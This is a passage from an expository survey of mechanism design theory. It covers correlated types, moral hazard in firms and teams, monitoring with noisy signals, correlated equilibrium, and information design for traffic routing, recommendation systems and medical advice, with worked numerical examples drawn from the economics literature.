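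With at least three agents, almost all distributions are identifiable, except when there are exactly three agents with two types each, where 87.5% are. With two agents, only independent distributions are identifiable, because when the two reports clash there is no third report to help identify the liar. Independent distributions, however, fail Crémer and McLean's condition. Correlation therefore does not in general let two traders avoid the inefficiency in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, although efficient trade may be possible for particular values.

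Two traders can still use an outsider whose budget balances only on average. Under VCG, the outsider pays out an amount equal to the gain from trade, and each trader ends up better off by the full gain. If the traders' values are suitably correlated, McAfee and Reny show that the outsider can charge each trader an entry fee that takes back almost all of that benefit. The outsider then collects nearly twice the gain from trade but pays out only an amount equal to the gain. It could return the profit to the traders as fixed sums, so that trade is efficient and nobody needs a subsidy on average.

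## Hidden actions and imperfect monitoring

Bets based on correlated types can make agents report their types honestly, but an agent who reports honestly may still neglect the work. If the designer sees every action, as the device in the flow-control network does, a strong enough threat makes agents obey, and the designer loses nothing. More often the designer sees only a result, such as a profit or a finished job, which also depends on luck or other people's work.

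### Making the agent bear the result

Suppose an agent's hidden action a brings in an expected revenue of R(a) and costs the agent c(a). If the agent is compliant but must at least break even on average, the designer orders the action that maximises R(a) − c(a), reimburses the cost, and keeps an expected surplus of S. If the agent is strategic, the designer can sell it the whole project for a fixed price of S. The agent then expects R(a) − c(a) − S, so it picks the same action and breaks even on average. The designer receives S whatever the revenue turns out to be, so the gap between its expected payoffs in the two cases is zero.

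This works if the agent is indifferent to risk and can afford to lose money when revenue is low. Economists call a cap on an agent's losses *limited liability*.

Myerson illustrates the cost of such a cap with an example about a manager. A project needs 100 units of capital and returns 240 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With good effort it succeeds with probability 1/2. With bad effort it succeeds with probability 1/4, but the manager gains a hidden private benefit of 30. Good effort yields an expected profit of 120 − 100 = 20, which is the investors' benchmark. Bad effort returns only 60 + 30 = 90, less than the 100 invested, so the project is worth undertaking only if the manager makes a good effort.

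Let A be the stake the manager forfeits if the project fails, and w his net pay if it succeeds. Good effort is worthwhile for him if

w/2 − A/2 ≥ 30 + w/4 − 3A/4

which simplifies to w + A ≥ 120. Success must leave him at least 120 better off than failure. If w is exactly 120 − A, he expects (120 − A)/2 − A/2 = 60 − A, and the investors get what remains of the 20:

| Manager's stake | Pay for success | Manager's expected gain | Investors' expected profit |
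|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 60 | −40 |
| 20 | 100 | 40 | −20 |
| 40 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 |

The investors reach the benchmark only if the manager can stake 60. If he can stake less than 40, they do better to abandon the project, and they then fall short of the benchmark by the full 20. Selling him the project outright would require him to put up 120, the capital plus the price of 20. A stake of 60 is enough because he has only one way to shirk. If he could also shirk by small amounts, he might need to bear more of the result.

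The manager's gain is a loss to the designer only if the designer doesn't count it. A designer who values everyone's money equally reaches a total gain of 20 even with a stake of zero, provided someone will cover the investors' loss of 40.

Myerson also considers physical punishment for failure, which hurts the manager without benefiting anyone. If the manager's stake A is below 60, the best plan pays him 60 for success, and for failure takes his stake and adds a punishment of 60 − A. His expected gain is then zero, but the punishment is carried out half the time and destroys value, so the investors' profit is A/2 − 10. This is short of 20 by half as much as without punishment. If the investors could also force the manager to serve, they could pay him nothing, threaten a punishment of 120, and keep the full 20. Myerson calls this a terrible solution and sees it as a reason why Soviet industrialisation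 may have needed either a privileged managerial elite or coerced labour.

The stake is unnecessary if success depends on hidden talent instead of hidden effort. Suppose a talented manager succeeds with probability 1/2 and an incompetent one with probability 1/4, and neither gets a private benefit. The investors can choose to fund only managers who say they are talented, and pay them no more than the normal value of their time. An incompetent manager then gains nothing by lying, so the ideal plan works without a stake.

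It works only because running the project brings the manager no profit. If investors compete until they just break even, a talented manager without a stake earns 40 for success. An incompetent manager can then expect 40/4 = 10 by claiming to be talented. A stake of 20 would restore honesty, because the manager would then earn 60 for success and a liar would expect 60/4 − 20 × 3/4 = 0. Myerson concludes that giving people ownership helps motivate hidden effort but can make honest communication harder.

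### Teams

When several people produce something together, one person's slacking may be impossible to tell from another's. Holmstrom (1982) studied this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, where partners can see their total output but not one another's efforts. A sharing rule must always divide exactly what they produced among them. If output rises smoothly with each partner's effort and the efficient plan requires effort from everyone, no such rule makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium.

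Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, starts with a tempting but incomplete proof. Each partner works efficiently only if an extra dollar of output raises that partner's pay by a dollar, and with two or more partners this would hand out more than a dollar. That argument overlooks rules under which pay jumps at certain levels of output. The full proof covers them:

1. Start from the efficient efforts, and suppose output falls short by a small amount ε. Any one of the n partners could have caused this alone.
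2. Pay depends only on output, so it is the same whoever was responsible. To deter every partner, each one's pay must fall by at least the cost of effort that partner would have saved.
3. At the efficient efforts, the last unit of effort costs exactly what it produces. Each partner would therefore have saved about ε.
4. Total pay must fall by about nε, but the rule can take away only the missing ε. With two or more partners, this is a contradiction.

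Suppose two partners produce output equal to the sum of their efforts, and effort a costs a partner a²/2. The total gain, output minus cost, is largest when each puts in 1. Output is then 2 and the total cost is 1, so the benchmark is 1. If they share output equally, each receives only half of what an extra unit of effort produces, so each puts in 1/2. Output is then 1, the total cost is 1/4 and the total gain is 3/4. By the same reasoning as in the proof, no other sharing rule does better as long as each partner's effort is predictable.

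A third party who absorbs the difference between the output and the partners' pay can restore the benchmark. Suppose each partner receives the whole output minus 1, and the third party receives the remainder, 2 minus the output. Each partner gets the full value of any extra effort, so both put in an effort of 1. Output is 2, each partner receives 1, and the third party gets nothing. Holmstrom sees running schemes that don't balance the budget as a new role for the principal, and argues that it gives firms whose owners and workers are partly separate an advantage over partnerships.

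However, the third party must be trustworthy. If one partner secretly rests, he loses only 0.5, but the third party gains 1, so the two could both profit from a private deal at the other partner's expense. The partners also need some wealth, since each owes 1 if output is zero. Border describes a kind of rule under which nobody can owe money. In the example, it could pay each partner 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. But both partners resting is then also an equilibrium, because a partner working alone would bear a cost of 2 to earn 0.9.

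*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen 1987) shows that breaking the budget does not generally restore the benchmark when partners are risk-averse. But risk aversion also makes new threats possible. Under what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, low output leads to fines for all partners but one, who is chosen at random and collects the fines. The money stays in the team, but the partners still want to avoid the draw because they dislike risk. Rasmusen finds that this contract reaches the benchmark in more cases than any other contract that balances the budget.

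### Finding out who slacked

Holmstrom's theorem depends on every partner being able to cause the same small shortfall. Legros and Matthews (1993) give the exact condition under which a partnership can be fully efficient, and many partnerships meet it. If each partner can choose among only a few levels of effort, slacking by different partners will usually lead to different outputs, so the output shows who slacked.

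Partnerships in which efforts must match can also be efficient. Suppose output is twice the *smaller* of the two efforts. The efficient efforts are again 1 each. If one partner cuts back slightly, output falls by twice that amount. Under equal sharing, that partner bears half of the loss, which equals the full value of the missing effort, so equal sharing reaches the benchmark.

Legros and Matthews also show that many other partnerships can come close to full efficiency if one partner occasionally does the wrong thing. In the example where efforts add up, let partner 2 always put in 1, and let partner 1 put in 1 but rest at random 1% of the time. Output is therefore 2 or 1. If partner 2 cuts back when partner 1 happens to be resting, output falls below 1, which partner 1 could not have caused alone. The sharing rule has two parts:

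- If output is below 1, partner 2 pays partner 1 about 25.
- Otherwise, partner 1 receives 0.5 plus the cost of the effort he must have made if partner 2 put in 1. Partner 2 gets the remainder.

Partner 1 is willing to rest now and then because his net gain is 0.5 whether he works or rests. Partner 2 could gain up to about 0.25 by slacking, but a 1% chance of paying a fine of 25 cancels this. The total gain averages 0.995, and in equilibrium nobody pays the fine.

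The partners' wealth limits how close they can get to efficiency. If partner 2 can lose at most 2, partner 1 has to rest about 11% of the time, and the average total gain is 0.947. When output is random, Legros and Matsushima (1991) find that efficiency depends only on the partnership's average liability, not on the individual limits.

A mediator can arrange such tests more flexibly by giving secret instructions. Obara and Rahman (2006), in *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships*, point out that this helps with monitoring the monitors. Suppose a guard must spend $1 to check whether a worker is working. If the worker always works, the guard can skip the check and report that the worker is working. But the mediator can secretly tell the worker to rest on one day in twenty, and charge the guard $20 whenever the report doesn't match the instruction. Skipping the check then costs the guard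 an average of $1, as much as it saves. A larger charge allows rarer rest days, so the designer can make the loss from idleness as small as they like.

If no outsider can collect the charge, someone in the team must receive it. Rahman and Obara (2010) conclude in *Mediated Partnerships* that every profitable deviation must then leave evidence that someone in the team did not deviate. The condition resembles the one that lets agents with correlated types bet among themselves. A mediator can often clear someone when a fixed plan could not, because different instructions can expose different deviations. *Mediated Contracts and Mechanism Design* shows that Myerson's direct mechanisms from 1982 already include these schemes, so they fit within the revelation principle.

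### When punishment falls on the obedient

Success in Myerson's project is a poor guide to effort, since half of all good managers fail. Yet when the manager has a stake of 60, the designer can do as well as with compliant agents. The money an unlucky manager loses goes to the investors, and his pay for success makes up for the loss on average. Mistaken punishment causes an overall loss when it destroys something, as jamming a network does.

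*The Theory of Intervention Games for Resource Sharing in Wireless Communications* proves that the gap between the benchmark, which assumes obedient users, and the best the manager can do with strategic users is positive when there are finitely many actions and signals, every signal can occur whatever the users do, the manager always prefers not to punish, and the users would not choose the best actions without punishment. To reach the benchmark, the manager must never punish obedient users. But every signal sometimes occurs when users obey, so the manager can never punish after any signal, and the users then have no reason to obey.

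In the paper's example, two users each choose low usage, 1, or high usage, 1.19. Each user's payoff is its usage multiplied by the quality of the service, which is either 5 or 1. The device sees only the quality and can shut the service down. Quality is good with probability 0.8 if one user chooses high usage and 0.65 if both do. The paper's formulas give these average payoffs, depending on how reliably quality is good when both users choose low usage:

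| Probability of good quality if both obey | Benchmark | Best with the device | No device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4.60 | 4.28 | 4.28 |
| 0.94 | 4.76 | 4.48 | 4.28 |
| 0.96 | 4.84 | 4.81 | 4.28 |

At 0.96, the device shuts the service down after about 80% of bad readings, even though both users are obeying. At 0.90, bad readings are too weak a signal of who is obeying, and the device is useless. At 0.94, the best plan has each user choose high usage about 31% of the time. This makes a further departure from low usage easier to detect from the quality, so the threat of a shutdown works better.

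Better evidence takes time to collect. Park and van der Schaar (2010), in *Designing Incentive Schemes Based on Intervention*, study five users who share a channel for 100 time slots. Each should transmit with probability 0.2 but is tempted to use 0.8. A monitoring device counts the slots in which nobody transmits, then decides whether to jam the remaining slots. Listening to 18 slots is best, since a single slot gives too little evidence to deter anyone and listening to 21 or more leaves too little time for punishment.

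The device then jams all the remaining slots if it has detected at most two idle ones, and jams part of the time if it has detected three. On average, about six of the 18 slots are idle when all users obey, but only one or two when one user cheats. The device still occasionally jams obedient users by chance, so the channel carries 0.37 packets per slot, compared with a benchmark of 0.41. Without the device, the channel would carry less than 0.01.

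### Rare and severe penalties

Noise is also costly when the agent dislikes risk, even if fines are only transfers. Suppose Myerson's manager has ample wealth but would pay 0.001 to avoid each unit of variance in his income. He will make a good effort only if success leaves him about 124 better off than failure. He wants 3.8 for bearing that risk, so the investors' profit cannot exceed 16.2.

A designer with a richer signal may do much better. Holmstrom (1979) shows that imperfect information about an agent's actions can improve on a contract based on the payoff alone when it reveals something about effort that the payoff doesn't. James Mirrlees had found an extreme case in the 1970s, in which the designer does best by paying a fixed wage and imposing a severe penalty for extremely bad results.

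Suppose output is the agent's effort plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. At the effort the designer wants, reducing output by one unit saves the agent one unit of utility. The designer sets a threshold some way below the expected output and penalises any result beneath it. To deter slacking, the penalty multiplied by the rise in its probability per unit of missing effort must equal 1:

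| Threshold, in standard deviations below expected output | Chance that an obedient agent is penalised | Penalty, in utility | Obedient agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 19 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 226 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 3 in 10 million | 673,000 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 8 in 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.10 |

With normal noise, output further below its expected level is stronger evidence of slacking, and there is no limit to how strong this evidence can get. As the designer lowers the output threshold for a penalty, the penalty therefore falls on fewer obedient agents for the same deterrent effect. An obedient agent's expected loss from the penalty is roughly 1 divided by the number of standard deviations between the threshold and expected output, and the designer can make up for it with a slightly higher wage. The gap between this outcome and the outcome with compliant agents shrinks towards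 zero as the threshold falls, but no single contract eliminates it.

The table also shows how slowly this happens and how large the penalties become. If the penalties are capped, a gap remains. The designer must also know the probabilities of very rare events. If an obedient agent's chance of falling five standard deviations short were really 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be 67 instead of 0.19, and the agent would refuse the job. Theorists often exclude such contracts by assumption. Swinkels and colleagues, for instance, limit how strongly any signal can indicate slacking, because otherwise a best contract might not exist.

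### Hidden types and hidden actions together

When ability and effort are both hidden, joint deviations become possible. Suppose an effort of a costs the agent a²/(2θ), where ability θ is 1 or 2 with equal odds. Output is effort plus noise that averages zero, and the designer maximizes expected output minus pay. An agent of either ability must expect at least to break even by taking part. The ideal effort is θ, which yields 0.5 from the less able agent and 1 from the more able one, so the benchmark is their average, 0.75.

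If only effort is hidden, the designer can sell the job to each type and lose nothing. If only ability is hidden, an able agent can claim to be less able and do the smaller task at half of what it would cost a less able agent. To reduce the information rent this creates, the designer asks the less able type for an effort of 2/3 instead of 1, and earns 0.667.

Now suppose both are hidden and pay rises linearly with output. An able agent who takes the contract meant for the other type also works harder than that type would, which doubles the rent for any given task. The designer can get at most 0.625 with such contracts.

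A penalty can discourage the extra work. Suppose the contract for the less able type deducts ten times the squared difference between output and that type's recommended effort. Noise alone will trigger deductions, but the designer knows their average size and can add it to the fixed pay. An able agent who takes this contract now gains little by exceeding the recommended effort, and the designer earns 0.665. Larger penalties bring profit as close to 0.667 as the designer likes, so the designer loses almost nothing more when effort is hidden as well as ability.

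Pierre Picard showed in 1987 that, under certain conditions, a designer with a risk-neutral agent of unknown ability does as well by observing noisy output as by observing effort. Roger Guesnerie, Picard and Patrick Rey extended the result in 1989. These schemes, like selling the project to the agent, work only if the agent is risk-neutral and can pay whatever penalty the noise produces.

*Who and How?* (Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, 2025) characterises all the incentive-compatible plans when the agent can choose any probability distribution of output, at a cost that depends on its type. To keep track of joint deviations, the mechanisms also recommend what an agent should do after a false report. One condition involves moving from a lower type to a higher one in small steps and adding up the agent's cost savings at each step. The total must be at least as large when the agent reports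 truthfully at every step as when it keeps reporting the lower type and acts accordingly.

Their examples show that technology can remove the problem of hidden effort. If the agent is risk neutral and an unpredictable output costs more to produce than a steady one with the same average, the designer should set each type a fixed output target and pay a bonus for reaching it. Any shortfall then proves disobedience, so the agent earns rent only from hidden ability. If unpredictable output is cheaper, the best plan can involve only the highest and lowest possible outputs, and asking more able types for better output is not enough to keep them honest.

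Swinkels and colleagues allow the agent to be risk averse, so that noise has a cost of its own. They solve the combined problem in three steps, which they call *decoupling*:

1. For each type, effort and level of utility, find the cheapest pay scheme that motivates the effort, as if the type were known.
2. Treat the resulting cost as given, and choose efforts and utilities as if only the type were hidden.
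3. Put the pay schemes from step 1 back into this plan.

The decoupled contract might still allow profitable joint deviations, in which an agent misreports ability and also departs from the recommended effort. These deviations don't pay off if recommended effort rises so fast with ability that the last unit of effort is more unpleasant for able agents than for less able ones, even though any given effort is easier for them. Able agents then have stronger incentives, and they would have to accept weaker ones if they claimed to be less able. Swinkels and colleagues show that decoupling works whenever the agent's alternatives to the job are good enough. Hidden ability and hidden effort usually both push effort below the efficient level, but in insurance their effects can oppose each other.

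Limited liability can remove the designer's reason to ask agents their types. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (Liu, 2025) studies a risk-neutral agent who has one of two possible types and can never receive a negative payment. Sometimes it is best to offer both types the same contract. Otherwise, the less able type's contract must stop rewarding some high outputs, or the more able type's contract must stop rewarding some low ones. When riskier output is harder for the agent to produce, a single contract is best exactly when a designer who knew the agent's type would give the more able type incentives at least as strong as the less able type's. *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2013) finds similar pooling when agents have private information about how each level of effort affects their chances of success. The types with the lowest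 chances all receive the same fixed payment, which gives them no reason to make an effort.

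## Designers who can only recommend

A mediator's secret instructions can expose a worker who rests, but they deter resting only if someone can then fine the worker. Many designers can neither fine nor pay. For example, a navigation app suggests a route, or a review site suggests a restaurant, and users then choose for themselves. Such a designer can influence users only through what each user knows when choosing.

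### Correlated equilibrium

Suppose two players each press or yield, as in Aumann's example, but with these payoffs:

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 presses |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Player 1 presses | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Compliant players both yield, for a total payoff of 12, which is the benchmark. Without a mediator, the game has three Nash equilibria, in which each player's strategy is best against the other's. In two of them, one player presses and the other yields, for a total of 9. In the third, each player independently yields with probability 2/3, for an average total of 9.33.

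A mediator can do better by drawing a pair of actions at random and telling each player only that player's own action. The players know the probability μ(s) of each combination s. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008), in *On the Value of Correlation*, restate the condition under which such a plan is what Aumann called a *correlated equilibrium*. For every player i, every recommendation sᵢ and every alternative tᵢ,

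Σ μ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

The sum runs over the other players' actions, s₋ᵢ. This is the obedience constraint for agents who have no types to report.

Let p be the probability that the mediator tells both players to yield, and q the probability of each outcome in which only one presses. A player told to press knows that the other will yield, and obeys because 7 is better than 6. A player told to yield obeys if 6p + 2q is at least 7p, which means p ≤ 2q. The best plan is therefore p = 1/2 and q = 1/4, which gives an expected total of 10.5 and leaves a gap of 1.5. The recommendations must be private, because a player who knew that both had been told to yield would press.

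Ashlagi and colleagues measure the two steps as ratios. The *enforcement value* is the benchmark divided by the best total under recommendations that agents obey, here 12/10.5 = 1.14. The *mediation value* is that second total divided by the total in the best Nash equilibrium, here 10.5/9.33 = 1.125. Both ratios change if a constant is added to every payoff. Adding 10, for example, would lower the enforcement value to 1.05, even though the difference between the benchmark and the best total under obeyed recommendations would still be 1.5.

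When payoffs are never negative, the mediation value of a game with two players and two actions each is at most 4/3. With a third player, or a third action for one player, it has no upper limit. In one three-player example, every player gets zero in every Nash equilibrium. A mediator can raise the total to 4.25 by tossing two coins. The first chooses the moves of players 2 and 3 together, and the second chooses player 1's move. Player 1 must not learn the result of the first coin, and without a mediator players 2 and 3 have no such shared secret.

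The enforcement value has no upper limit even with two players and two actions, because a player with a dominant strategy ignores advice to play anything else, however much everyone would gain from following it.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, compare this mediator with more powerful ones. A mediator might ask players to commit to its advice before they hear it. This makes no difference when each player has only two actions, because a player who rejects the advice and picks one action behaves differently only when the advice is to take the other. A mediator who acts on the players' behalf achieves more, because it can use the other players' actions to punish anyone who opts out. In the example, it would press against a player who opted out, leaving that player with at most 2. Both players would rather delegate and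 receive 6 each, so this mediator reaches the benchmark.

### Sharing facilities

Ashlagi and colleagues also study simple congestion games, in which each player picks one facility and receives a payoff that depends on how many others pick it. Their limits on the mediation value are:

| Players | Facilities | Payoff as more players use a facility | Mediation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | any pattern | up to 4/3 |
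| 2 | any number | any pattern | at most 2 |
| 2 | any number | never rises | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | never rises | no limit |
| any number | 2 | never rises, linear | at most 1.618 |

In a version of their three-player example, recommendations help a great deal but still fall far short of what compliant players would achieve. Server A gives 10,000 to a lone player, 4 each to two players and 3.99 each to three. Server B gives 4.01 to a lone player and nothing to anyone if it has more than one. With compliant players, one would use A and two would use B, for a total of 10,000. The best Nash equilibrium yields a total of 12.2, and the best recommendations yield 36.9.

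A player told to use B gains 0.02 by obeying if nobody else is there, and loses 4 if the mediator also sent someone else. So the mediator can send two players to B only about once in 400 times. Ashlagi and colleagues make both ratios as large as they like by increasing the lone user's prize and reducing the gain from obeying.

Advice is useless in some of these games. If the facilities are identical and their payoffs meet a concavity condition, the best Nash equilibrium already reaches the benchmark. Advice usually can't help either when there are so many drivers that each has a negligible effect on traffic and they all know the road conditions, even though the traffic is inefficient. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021) show that, under a convexity condition, every correlated equilibrium of such a game is a mixture of its ordinary equilibria. To improve the traffic, the designer has to know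 something the drivers don't.

### Routing by recommendation

The study of what such a designer should reveal is called *information design*. Das, Kamenica and Mirka, in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, give an example with two roads, with delays converted here into minutes. Roadworks affect the highway on half of all days and delay everyone on it by 60 minutes. On other days the highway causes no delay. The back road causes a delay of 20 minutes plus 120 minutes times the share of drivers who use it. Only the app knows whether there are roadworks.

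| | Share on back road, no roadworks | Share on back road, roadworks | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers know nothing | 1/12 | 1/12 | 30.0 |
| Drivers know everything | 0 | 1/3 | 30.0 |
| Private recommendations | 0 | 1/6 | 28.3 |
| Compliant drivers | 0 | 1/6 | 28.3 |

When informed drivers learn of roadworks, they move to the back road until it is as slow as the highway, and the detour saves nobody any time. If drivers were compliant, only one in six would take the back road, and its delay would be 40 minutes.

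The app can reach the benchmark by sending one driver in six, chosen at random, to the back road on days with roadworks and otherwise recommending the highway. A driver sent to the back road knows that there are roadworks and prefers the back road's 40 minutes to the highway's 60. A driver told to take the highway thinks there are roadworks with probability 5/11. The back road would save this driver 20 minutes if there are roadworks and add 20 if the day is clear. A clear day is slightly more likely, so the driver takes the highway.

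Withholding information works because advice only has to be worth following on average across the situations in which an agent hears it. The app makes its advice credible on days with roadworks by giving the same advice on clear days, when its interests and the drivers' coincide.

A public road sign could not do this, because all drivers would share the same belief whatever it displayed. They would spread out until their expected delay equalled the highway's, which averages 30 minutes over all days, however informative the sign is.

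Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, in *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games*, find exactly when private recommendations reach the benchmark on two roads. One road's condition is public, and only the designer knows the other's. Each road takes an hour longer when everyone uses it than when it is empty, and conditions are never so bad that everyone avoids a road. Let d be the number of hours by which the known road would be faster if both were empty. It varies from day to day, with mean D and variance σ². The designer can reach the benchmark if and only if

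σ² ≥ 2|D| − D²

The condition follows from the obedience constraints. Compliant drivers would put a share 1/2 + d/4 on the known road, which leaves it faster by d/2. The designer therefore recommends the uncertain road with probability 1/2 − d/4, and drivers who get that recommendation obey if the average of (1/2 − d/4) · d/2 is at most zero, which simplifies to 2D ≤ D² + σ². The constraint for the known road is the same with the sign of D reversed.

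If the roads are equally good on average, the designer can always reach the benchmark. Otherwise, some drivers must take a road that looks worse, and they will do so only if they learn enough about that day's conditions from the recommendation.

*On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) extends the analysis to networks with more roads. In its two-road example, the known road takes 2 hours when empty, and the other takes either 1.8 + x or 1.8 − x hours, with equal odds. The condition then requires x to be at least 0.6. When x is slightly below that, at 0.5, the best recommendations fall short of the benchmark by only about 1.4 seconds per driver, compared with over two minutes when drivers get no advice.

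The gap can be much larger on other networks. Das and colleagues also consider two routes, each with one stretch that always takes an hour and one congested stretch. The congested stretch takes w hours times the share of drivers on it, where w is equally likely to be 1 or 1.75. A bridge lets drivers use both congested stretches and skip both fixed-time ones.

Compliant drivers would never cross the bridge, and their trips would average 1.69 hours. Informed selfish drivers average 2 hours, and the best private recommendations reduce this only to 1.90, about 30% of the way to 1.69. The ideal plan is the same for both values of w, so drivers would learn nothing about w from advice to avoid the bridge. About 45% of them would cross anyway, and trips would again average 2 hours. To make its advice informative, the app has to send 66% of drivers over the bridge when w is 1 and 23% when it is 1.75.

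These schemes also assume that drivers have no better source of information. Das and colleagues point out that a rival app could attract customers by telling them more, even though all drivers would be worse off if everyone knew more. Drivers can also learn from experience. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis find cases in which the designer should reveal conditions fully on the second day, so that nobody takes the uncertain road on the first day just to learn about it. If the designer could track who had disobeyed, it could punish them by refusing further advice, and over a long enough period this could induce patient drivers to follow any routing plan.

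Real people may not respond as the theory predicts. *For the ‘Greater Good’* (Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol, 2024) reports an online experiment with 2,600 subjects in which a recommendation policy designed to maximise group welfare did no better than full information.

### Persuading someone to go first

In the routing problem, the designer already has the information it needs, but a review site learns only from its users. Each user would rather eat at the restaurant that looks best than test another for the benefit of later customers. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) characterises the best disclosure policy for a planner who faces such users one after another. The planner sees every result and controls what each user learns about earlier ones.

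Suppose restaurant A is worth 1 or 7 to every user, with equal odds, and the site already knows which. Restaurant B is worth 9 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, and nobody has tried it. Users therefore expect 4 from A and 3 from B. If A is worth 7, a user sent to B loses 4 on average, but every later user gains 2/3 on average, so the total gain exceeds the loss if more than six others follow. A site with many compliant users would always send the first one to B. If the site published what it knew, nobody would try B when A was worth 7.

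With strategic users, the site can hide its experiments among recommendations that are good for the user:

1. It sends the first user to B whenever A is worth 1, and half the time when A is worth 7. Obeying gains the user 2 on average in the first case and loses 4 in the second. The first case is twice as likely, so the user is just willing to obey.
2. It sends the second user to B if B has turned out to be better, or if nobody has tried it yet. The recommendation may now reflect a real discovery, such as A being worth 1 and B being worth 9. This makes it attractive enough for the site to complete the experiment every time.
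3. It sends everyone else to the better restaurant.

With probability 1/4, the experiment happens one user later than it would with compliant users, resulting in a loss of 2/3. The gap is therefore 1/6 in total, however many users follow. If the designer published everything, each later user would lose 1/3 on average.

Results are usually noisier. One bad meal, for example, doesn't prove that a restaurant is bad. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) measures performance by *regret*, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. With T users and a fixed number of options, the paper's algorithm has regret that grows no faster than about √T, up to a logarithmic factor. The best algorithms for compliant users have the same growth rate, so the gap per user between the two shrinks to zero as T grows. The paper also shows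 how to convert any learning algorithm into one whose recommendations users will follow, though the conversion multiplies average regret by a constant.

These constants depend on users' initial beliefs and can be arbitrarily large, even with two options. Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, show that the resulting loss can be confined to a start-up phase when beliefs about the options are independent. They study Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. Once the designer has enough results for every option, users are willing to follow its recommendations. The designer must fix the date of the switch to Thompson sampling in advance, because a date that depended on the results could reveal them.

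The length of the start-up phase depends mainly on how firmly users hold their beliefs. For two common families of beliefs, the length grows only polynomially with the number of options but exponentially with the strength of the beliefs. The designer can explore faster over time because each discovery makes its later recommendations more valuable, as with the second user in the restaurant example. If all options look equally good at the start, the designer doesn't need a start-up phase.

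Sellke and Slivkins show that, under mild conditions, the designer can get users to try an option if and only if each alternative might turn out worse than users initially expect that option to be. In the example, A might be worth 1, which is less than the 3 that users expect from B. If A's possible values were 3.5 and 7 instead, no recommendation could get anyone to try B. Users would then lose 1.25 each on average, so the total gap would grow with every user.

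### Asking agents what they know

The drivers and diners had no private information. If agents do have some, the designer may want to ask for it. A designer who asks must prevent agents from misreporting to get more useful advice or to influence the advice others receive.

The second motive can make the reports useless. *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* studies a platform that knows the state of the market and recommends prices to competing firms. Each firm privately knows the demand for its own product and wants its rivals to charge more. If reporting higher demand led the platform to recommend higher prices to rivals, every firm would exaggerate. Without payments, the platform can therefore provide information only about the state of the market. With suitable fees, it can get firms to reveal their demand and give them the same expected profits before fees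 as if it had already known that demand. Such fees help firms at their customers' expense. A designer who cared only about consumers would reveal nothing about the market or about rivals' demand.

Relying on agents' reports can leave a designer worse off even when agents don't affect one another's payoffs. *The Capacity Cost of Informational Screening* (Kuwahara, 2026) considers a service that advises doctors on whether to prescribe an antibiotic. The service knows which patients would benefit and wants to keep prescriptions within a ceiling, but it cannot stop a doctor from prescribing. Each doctor has a private estimate, p, of the probability that the antibiotic suits the patient.

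Suppose three doctors have one patient each, and the ceiling is two prescriptions. The doctors' estimates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and a suitable patient gains as much from the drug as an unsuitable one loses. Compliant doctors would prescribe to every suitable patient, or to two of them if all three were suitable. On average, 1.375 patients would benefit and none would be harmed.

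The service could draw lots to choose which patient goes without. A suitable patient then misses out with probability 1/12. On average, a doctor who prescribes after being told not to would gain p/12 from suitable patients and lose 1 − p from unsuitable ones, so the doctor obeys if p is at most 12/13, or about 92%. If no doctor were more confident than that, the service could reach the benchmark without asking anything, but a doctor who is 99% sure will ignore advice not to prescribe.

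If the service could observe the estimates, it could solve this problem by turning down the least confident doctor when all three patients are suitable. A doctor who is 99% sure would then almost never be turned down when the patient is suitable, so they would accept a refusal as a sign that the patient is unsuitable. All the doctors would obey, and the gap would be zero.

If the service has to ask doctors how confident they are, they will all claim to be certain. The service can't charge for such a claim, so it can only deter false ones by giving worse advice, sometimes telling doctors who report high confidence to prescribe to an unsuitable patient. Doctors who really are confident mind this less, because their patients are rarely unsuitable. But these harmful prescriptions also count towards the ceiling.

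Kuwahara assumes that estimates can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, even arbitrarily close to certainty. Under this assumption, some harmful use is unavoidable whenever the service can keep within the ceiling. Every policy that maximises welfare, or only minimises harm, also gives up some beneficial use. To preserve all beneficial use, the service would have to limit harmful recommendations to cases where suitable patients leave places free. If it gives up a little beneficial use, it can concentrate harmful recommendations on the most confident doctors, whose patients are rarely unsuitable. In the three-doctor example, the policy that maximises welfare has about 0.06% less beneficial use and 34% less harmful use than the least harmful policy that preserves all beneficial use.

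The loss arises because the limit of two prescriptions must hold every time. If it had to hold only on average, the service could tell each doctor whether the patient was suitable, since on average only 1.5 of the three patients are.

With a ceiling of one prescription and uniform estimates, no policy based on doctors' reports can stay within the ceiling. Yet with two doctors and equal gains and losses, a service that could observe their estimates would reach the benchmark by favouring the more confident doctor. Having doctors choose from a finite list of answers, such as "sure" and "unsure", doesn't help either, because Kuwahara proves that the number of doctors who do so must be smaller than the ceiling.

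## Linking many decisions when payments are not available

Doctors overstate their confidence to an advisory service when a false claim has no consequences for them. A designer could charge for such claims. Without payments, a designer who faces the same agents in many decisions can discourage exaggeration by limiting how often each agent may make each claim. An agent who exaggerates now has one fewer strong claim left for a later decision that matters more.

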